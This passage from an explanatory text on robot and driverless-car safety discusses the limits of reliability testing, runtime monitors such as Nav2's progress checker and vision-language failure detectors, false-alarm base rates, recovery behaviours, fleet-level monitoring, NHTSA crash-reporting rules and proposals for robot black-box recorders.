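λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + …

A robot might fail 0.5 times per 1,000 kilometres on clear pavements and 20 times on snow. Its overall rate would be 0.7 in a city where 1% of its driving is on snow, and 4.4 where 20% is. Weighting the rates by share of driving works only for conditions the robot has already met often enough to give a rate.

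### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems must fail so rarely that no trial could be long enough to measure their failure rate. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considered software for uses such as aircraft control. If the permitted chance of failure is one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, the software must run for an average of ten billion hours between failures. With ten copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of about 114,000 years. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

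Testing would still take too long if engineers repaired faults as they found them and extrapolated the improvement. In one experiment, repairs cut a program's chance of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1% over six versions. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli extended that trend to the required level of reliability. They estimated that testers would have to find 23 faults, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

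Redundancy does not remove the problem either. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, each version has a one-in-a-million chance of error every time it runs, and the majority decides. If the versions run once a second and fail independently, the system fails about once in 90 million hours. If their errors coincide, it could fail as often as once in about 90 hours. Showing that the errors rarely coincide would take almost as much testing as the whole system would need. The same difficulty applies to a robot whose camera and lidar may both miss clean glass.

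Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their similar argument from the early 1990s and found that it still held. They argue that what a team can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence, so no single limit applies to all software. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible, but the simulator and the rule for deciding whether a run passed then become sources of doubt. Littlewood and Strigini also distinguish evidence that a program has no faults from evidence that its failure rate is below a certain level. A short emergency-stop program might qualify for a claim of no faults, but a delivery robot's whole driving system probably could not, since nobody can fully specify correct behaviour on a pavement.

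Others disagree about how to respond to the limit. Ladkin (2005) recommends giving up claims of very low dangerous-failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case and helps to show that a company has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable. He accepts that it will not be practical everywhere, so he expects standards not to require it. He also warns that a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

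These positions are compatible for most mobile robots, because many of their failures are common enough to measure. The STRANDS robots travelled only 75 metres, on average, between successful recoveries. If a fleet of 1,000 delivery robots, each working ten hours a day, caused no serious injuries for 300 days, that would support a claim of less than one serious injury per million hours. Supporting a claim of less than one per billion hours would take more than 800 years without a serious injury. Even the 300-day result would require robots already working among the public, with their software unchanged throughout.

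Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a system could start work under a less demanding requirement if society accepts the risk. For a delivery robot, that could mean running a small fleet at walking pace on a few streets. They consider this a social and political choice, and say engineers should not disguise it by claiming more than their tests can prove.

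## Monitoring robots in service

A robot that has passed its trials will still encounter places and people that the trials did not include. A runtime monitor can check for problems while the robot is working and raise an alarm. The robot then needs a safe way to respond, and its operator needs a way to notice problems that appear only across a whole fleet.

### A progress check in detail

Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package for robots, includes one of the simplest monitors. According to the source code, Nav2's *simple_progress_checker.cpp*, a robot must by default move more than 0.5 metres within 10 seconds. The check works like this:

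1. Store the robot's position and the time as a baseline.
2. At each later check, calculate the straight-line distance from the baseline to the robot's current position.
3. If the distance is more than 0.5 metres, make the current position and time the new baseline.
4. If it is not, and more than 10 seconds have passed since the baseline, report a failure.

Checking whether a robot is making progress towards its goal detects one that freezes in front of a gap it could pass. It also detects one whose wheels spin in sand, unless the robot estimates its position by counting wheel turns.

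The default settings of the Navigation2 progress checker imply a minimum speed of 5 centimetres per second. A robot moving safely past a hospital bed at 4 centimetres per second triggers a false alarm because it covers only 40 centimetres in 10 seconds instead of the required 50. Forum user ninamwa (2020) ran into this problem after lowering a robot's speed and, in *Configuring the progress checker in Navigation2*, quoted documentation that recommends a longer time limit for slow robots.

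A robot that turns on the spot to look for a way out also fails the check, because its position does not change. A variant, Nav2's *PoseProgressChecker*, therefore also counts a turn of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) as progress. However, with this variant a robot could spin in place indefinitely without raising an alarm.

Neither version tests whether the robot is getting closer to its goal. A robot that drives in a circle 60 centimetres across keeps moving more than half a metre from its last baseline, so it can circle forever undetected. In a circle 40 centimetres across, it would fail the original check after 10 seconds but could still pass the variant, which counts turning as progress. A robot that shuttles between two blocked doors also passes. Measuring the length of the remaining route would expose both kinds of loop, but it could cause a false alarm when the robot finds a door closed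 and correctly takes a longer route.

### Other kinds of monitor

Other monitors use different information, and each has its own blind spot.

| Monitor | Input | Test | Typical response | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress check | Position over time | Has the robot moved far enough? | Start a recovery movement | Driving in circles |
| Motion comparison | Commanded and measured speed | Do they differ by more than a limit? | Stop the wheels | Driving exactly as commanded to the wrong place |
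| Formal rules | The software's commands and its estimate of the scene | Does every rule hold? | Block the command | Hazards the sensors missed or no rule covers |
| Anomaly detector | Sensor readings or images | Are they unlike those from normal operation? | Slow down or ask a person | Dangers that were common in the training data |
| Perception-error predictor | Camera images | Do they resemble images that misled the software before? | Slow down or use another sensor | Errors missing from its training data |

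The slip check on the Mars rover Opportunity was a motion comparison, and more elaborate comparisons can also suggest what went wrong. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which several mathematical models of a robot run side by side, one for normal operation and one for each known fault. If the model of a stuck left wheel predicts the measured motion better than the normal model does, that wheel is probably stuck.

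A formal rule states a condition precisely enough for software to test it in every cycle. A driverless car might have the rule "after stopping for a school bus, stay still until the bus folds in its stop arm". This rule could have blocked the command that sent Waymo's cars past school buses in 2025, whatever the planner had calculated about impeding the bus. But it would not help if the software failed to recognise the bus, because the condition would not apply.

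Checks on individual components have a similar limit. For hospital robots that move beds and trolleys, Mitrevski and colleagues wrote one monitor that tests whether the computer recognises each laser scanner and another that tests whether the scanner is sending data. A scanner pointed at clean glass would pass both tests even if it failed to detect the glass.

An anomaly detector learns from normal operation, so engineers do not have to list every possible problem. One kind of detector compresses the sensor readings and then tries to reconstruct them. After training on normal data, it reconstructs ordinary readings well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error raises the alarm. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes another approach, based on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network calculates from an image, and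 similar scenes get similar numbers. In a simple version, the alarm score is

score = distance from the current embedding to the nearest stored normal one

A monitor that scores how unusual a whole scene is can flag familiar objects in an odd combination, such as a stop sign pictured on a billboard. However, a scene can be unusual without being dangerous. A carnival parade might score higher than a clean glass door, which looks like many other doors.

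Some monitors predict only perception errors. In 2019, Sadegh Rabiee and Joydeep Biswas described one for robots that detect obstacles with stereo cameras. During training, the robot also carries a depth sensor, and the software learns which parts of an image tend to go with disagreement between the sensor and the cameras. It can later warn of likely errors using the cameras alone. But if the cameras and the depth sensor both miss a pane of glass during training, they agree, and the software learns nothing from the mistake.

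### What experiments have measured

*Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (Jeong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on a neural network that steers a robot from camera images and written directions. The network contains more than a thousand attention heads, parts that weight some words and images more than others. The researchers found a few heads that normally focus on one part of the directions at a time and move along the text as the robot advances. When the robot strays, their focus tends to spread out. The monitor tracks three of these heads and raises an alarm if their focus stays widely spread for nine steps in a row.

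On 1,839 simulated runs in buildings not used in training, this monitor detected 41.9% of the runs that went off course, with false alarms on 9.6% of the good runs. A check for lack of movement detected 29.6%, with false alarms on 5.9% of the good runs. A third monitor, which flagged forward commands that did not move the robot, detected only 1.5% of the bad runs and gave false alarms on 6.3% of the good ones. Comparing commands with motion misses such failures because a robot heading down the wrong corridor still moves as commanded.

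Even the best of the three missed more than half the bad runs. It may also respond late, since the network on the team's physical robot runs about once every three seconds and nine steps take about 30 seconds.

Other monitors use a vision-language model to check whether something is wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports tests of one called Sentinel on a robot that had to close a box. One part checks whether the robot's successive actions are consistent, and the other prompts a vision-language model to assess from video whether the task is progressing. Together they detected all the failures, with 13% false alarms.

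Video made a large difference, because the model raised many false alarms when it received only a single image. In one typical answer, it labelled the robot "clearly failing" because time had run out and the lids were still open. The tests used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old, so newer models might depend less on video.

*Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Sotomi, Kodi et al., 2025) describes a similar approach, tested on a wheeled robot indoors. One model captions the camera image, and a language model then classifies the scene as hazardous, in conflict with the robot's task, or clear. The system was right in 114 of 125 trials (91.2%), but this figure does not separate missed hazards from false alarms. The team also staged the hazards with large printed pictures that filled much of the robot's view, and a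 real spill in the corner of an image would be harder to detect.

The monitor took between 2.5 and 25.2 seconds to answer, with 84% of answers arriving within 14 seconds. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels 7 metres in 14 seconds. A monitor this slow might detect a blocked corridor in time for the robot to take another route, but it could not replace the fast check that stops the robot before it hits a child.

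### Why most alarms can be false

Good detection rates can be misleading when trouble is rare. Suppose a robot is in trouble in 1 of every 1,000 checks. Its monitor catches 99% of these cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 checks:

- 100 checks find the robot in trouble, and 99 of them raise an alarm.
- 99,900 checks find it working normally, and 999 of them raise an alarm.

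Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9%. In general, if p is the share of checks in which the robot is in trouble, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = pd/(pd + (1 − p)f)

With one check a second, a robot working ten hours a day would raise about 360 false alarms each day, and its operators would soon start to ignore them.

The same calculation applies to Jeong and colleagues' results. The robot went off course in 44% of their test runs, so about 77% of the attention monitor's alarms would be real. Each alarm becomes less trustworthy as the robot improves. If a better robot went off course in only 1% of runs, and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 4% of its alarms would be real.

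Repeating the check can help. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm only after three positive results in a row, and errors in successive checks are independent. It still detects 97% of problems (0.99³), while the false-alarm rate falls to one in a million (0.01³). About 99.9% of alarms are then real. Each alarm comes two checks later, a delay that matters little if the robot is stuck but could be dangerous if it is rolling towards stairs.

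But errors in successive checks are rarely independent. A shiny floor that causes a camera error now will probably cause another a second later. Suppose half the false alarms come from lasting causes and half from random noise. Requiring three positive checks in a row removes nearly all the random false alarms but none of the lasting ones, so the false-alarm rate only falls from 1% to about 0.5%. The share of alarms that are real rises from 9% to only 16%. A second monitor that uses other information, such as wheel speed, would help more because a shiny floor is less likely to affect both.

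How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each one costs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, derive a break-even point for a robot that stops and starts again after each alarm. In simplified form, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate is

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × saving/cost

where "saving" is what an early stop saves when the robot really would have failed, and "cost" is what a needless stop wastes. If the two are equal, the monitor in the example above can afford a false-alarm rate of only about 0.1%. Its actual rate of 1% is worthwhile only if a caught failure saves at least ten times what a false alarm costs.

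The team applied the full formula to simulated robot arms. Even an ideal monitor, which detected every failure immediately, would be worth using only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs. The real monitors scored favourably on the usual measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 assessments, but acting on their alarms was not better overall than ignoring them in any of 15 comparisons. Stopping early saved only time in these tests. If it prevented an injury, the benefit would be much greater, and a monitor with many more false alarms could be worth having.

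### What the robot does after an alarm

An alarm's value also depends on what the robot can still do. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored failed simulations to earlier moments and tried different responses. For one control program, only 14 of 66 failed runs contained a moment from which continuing gave at least an even chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm froze, sometimes released its object and then pulled back, raised the number to 34. In some other tests, the same recovery made success less likely.

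Mobile robots have a wider choice of responses, and each can create a new hazard.

Slowing down gives the robot more time to collect readings, but it can also create hazards. If a car on a freeway drops from 65 to 25 miles per hour, a car travelling 100 metres behind it at the original speed will reach it in under six seconds unless the driver brakes. Indoors, slowing down can trigger another monitor. If a robot responds to a doubtful image by slowing to 4 centimetres per second, Nav2's default progress check will report a failure 10 seconds later, and the resulting recovery movement may be riskier than moving slowly.

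Stopping is safer in a quiet corridor than in a fire exit or on a level crossing. To stop, a drone must either hover, which drains its battery, or land on whatever is below.

Backing out takes the robot over ground it has just crossed, but most robots have their best sensors at the front. Hawes and colleagues turned their robot's head-mounted depth camera backwards before the robot reversed. After backing out, a robot may still return to the same trap. Jeong and colleagues' robot drives back to its last good position after an alarm, but they warn that the steering network may repeat its error if its stored history still contains the wrong turn.

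A person can understand situations that the software cannot, but only if someone is available and has good information. Waymo's cars waited for answers during the San Francisco power cut. One Waymo car drove past a school bus after an agent gave it the wrong answer. People nearby can also help, as when Hawes and colleagues' robots asked for a push, but nobody would respond in an empty office at night.

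A robot's safest move is sometimes to leave its operating domain, for example by pulling off the road onto a verge. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes software that prepares such escapes in advance. Engineers supply descriptions of suitable places, such as "vacant road shoulders" for cars and "empty flat roofs" for drones, and the software looks for matching places nearby. It must also avoid dangers unrelated to the original alarm, such as a roof on fire. After an escape, the robot may be in a place where nobody has tested it and have no approved way to return.

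The order of responses matters because each one takes time. Hawes and colleagues' software works through a list of recovery behaviours until one succeeds or the list runs out. If a robot stuck in a doorway tries four behaviours for 15 seconds each before asking for help, it blocks the doorway for a minute, so a robot stuck in a fire exit should ask for help first.

### Looking for patterns across a fleet

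To find out whether a fault is becoming more common, the operator has to combine logs from many robots, because a single robot's monitor cannot show this. The logs need to include software versions, places, commands and responses to alarms. Video is difficult to include because it fills storage quickly. A camera that produces 5 megabytes per second fills a 128-gigabyte card in about seven hours. If the robot saves only the minute before and after each alarm, the operator loses the evidence of any odd behaviour that did not trigger one.

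Comparing event rates before and after a software release can reveal a new fault. Suppose robots had four events in two million miles on an old release and 12 in the same distance on its replacement. If the true rates were equal, each of the 16 events would be as likely to fall under one release as the other. The newer release would have 12 or more only about 4% of the time, so the increase deserves investigation. For a rise from one event to three, the same calculation gives 31%.

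A company that compares 50 kinds of event after every release should expect about two false signals as strong as the one with a 4% chance of arising by luck, so the base-rate problem also applies to the whole fleet. Miles can also be the wrong measure of exposure, as with Coco's glass shelters. Waymo's faulty release spread soon after schools had reopened, when its cars would have met more school buses anyway, so events per stopped bus are more informative than events per mile.

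Waymo found the first known event through field monitoring on 22 September, 44 days before it began rolling out its hotfix on 5 November. The event did not lead to a citation, according to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, so a company that relied on the police would have missed it. Waymo recognised only later that this event was the first caused by the fault. Of the 44 days, 38 passed before Waymo decided on the hotfix, while engineers were finding the cause and writing the change.

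The report's chronology lists no restriction on service during those 44 days. The main advantage of a restriction over a repair is that it can begin before anyone knows the cause. Suppose a fleet illegally passes one school bus a day, and 80% of these events happen in two hours around the start and end of school. Keeping the cars off the road for those two hours would prevent about 35 of the 44 events. The company would lose two hours of business a day, and some passengers would have to drive or walk. Waymo later restricted freeway driving in response to its construction-zone fault before the repair was ready.

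Complaints can reveal behaviour that a monitor may not be looking for. Neighbours reported both the honking in San Francisco and the stream of empty cars in the Atlanta cul-de-sac. But complaints depend on who is awake, who has a camera and who knows where to complain, so a lack of complaints does not prove that a fleet is behaving well. Citations also miss some violations. If police notice one violation in four, 12 citations correspond to about 48 violations.

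Regulators can also find patterns across companies. In a letter of 8 July 2026, NHTSA told developers of driverless cars that vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Members of Congress then introduced a bill that would require emergency hotlines and the ability to keep vehicles out of marked areas. If someone sends it in time, a command that closes a street to the whole fleet could protect an emergency scene even if the cars cannot recognise the scene.

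### What companies have to report

The main US reporting rule for driverless cars is a Standing General Order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), was issued in April 2025, took effect on 16 June 2025 and expires three years after it was issued. It applies to the companies on an attached list and covers crashes on publicly accessible roads if the automated system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

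A company must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, if any vehicle involved strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an air bag opens. For driverless cars, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Less serious crashes of driverless cars go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Crashes with less damage are also included if the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

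| Event involving a driverless car | Report required |
|---|---|
| It hits a cyclist, who has a minor injury | Within five days |
| It breaks the glass of a bus shelter | In the following month |
| Another car bumps into it and causes $500 of damage | None |
| It passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone | None |
| It blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes | None |

The order counts a crash between other road users if a driverless car may have contributed to it, for example by braking suddenly. But most of the unintended behaviour in Waymo's recalls and service failures involved no crash, so NHTSA would not have learned of it through the order. The agency can still investigate behaviour it learns about in other ways, as it did with the school buses.

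The 2025 changes also reduced the information NHTSA receives. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that companies used to report every driverless crash, and had one day to report the most serious. They also had to file a confirmation in any month when they had nothing to report. Without that confirmation, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that files no reports had no crashes or failed to report them. The agency estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on reports, down from 31,319, and argues that the changes preserve the information its investigators need. It often followed up several days later anyway, and companies usually contacted it directly about notable crashes.

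NHTSA is seeking approval to collect the crash reports for another three years. Its older early-warning system would be a poor substitute, because it collects data only quarterly, does not identify vehicles with automated driving, and covers deaths and injuries only if somebody has alleged a defect. The crash reports also have errors. NHTSA says on its data page that, under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes reported driver-assistance systems as driverless ones, or vice versa.

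US federal rules on how driverless cars behave on the road are still at an early stage. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is developing them. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating such vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A month later it allowed Zoox, a robotaxi company, to deploy cars that do not meet some existing vehicle standards. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) reports that the agency can set operating conditions for Zoox and update them as the technology matures. The agency can therefore restrict or expand one fleet without writing a rule for all of them.

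Pavement robots mostly fall outside this system. The order covers vehicles made "primarily for use on public roads", and its April 2025 list does not include DoorDash or Coco. The Coco robot that broke a bus shelter in Chicago probably would not appear in the federal data, though a driverless car that did the same would. DoorDash's Dot is harder to classify because it also uses roads and bike lanes. A city or state can make reporting a condition of a robot's permit, but there appears to be no national order for pavement robots comparable to NHTSA's.

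General product-safety law covers home robots. In the United States, a company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Since December 2024, European Union rules have required manufacturers to report accidents in which a product caused death or serious harm to health. A vacuum cleaner that stays trapped on a black-bordered rug meets neither condition. If its owner tapes over the cliff sensors and it then falls down the stairs onto someone, the company may have to report the injury, but the useful warning was the earlier trouble with the rug.

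### Recorders for robots

In 2017, the robotics researcher Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, who studies responsible technology, proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store sensor readings and the software's internal state. They called it ethical because investigators need such a record to find out why a robot caused harm and who is responsible.

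Mitrevski and colleagues built a recorder for their hospital robots to help technicians diagnose faults remotely. It is a small separate computer designed to have its own power supply, so it should keep working if the robot's main computer fails. It records the robot's internal messages without interfering with them, converts them to a common format and timestamps each entry. The team planned for the robot to copy the data to a central server when it returns to its charger. Storage space limits how long the recorder can keep data.

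A recorder would help settle some open questions about robots in the news. A record of the planned path could show why the Serve robot in Chicago turned towards the bus shelter. In Arizona, a record could show whether Dot failed to detect the police cordon or detected it but had no suitable rule. If a robot uses a neural network, the log may not contain a readable reason for its decision. Engineers can still feed the recorded readings into the same software and change one detail at a time, such as by removing the flashing lights, to see whether the decision changes. This works only if the recorder also stores the software version and the company keeps a copy of that version.

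Access to the record matters as much as its contents. If only the company can read it, the public has to rely on the company's account, as it does in the Chicago and Arizona cases. Giving investigators a sealed copy would solve this, but a robot's cameras also record passers-by or, in a home, the family. Recording distances and commands instead of video would protect their privacy but would lose some evidence.

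Even a complete log contains only what the robot sensed. If every sensor missed the glass in Chicago, the log would show open space where the pane stood, and investigators would need a photograph of the shelter to explain the crash.
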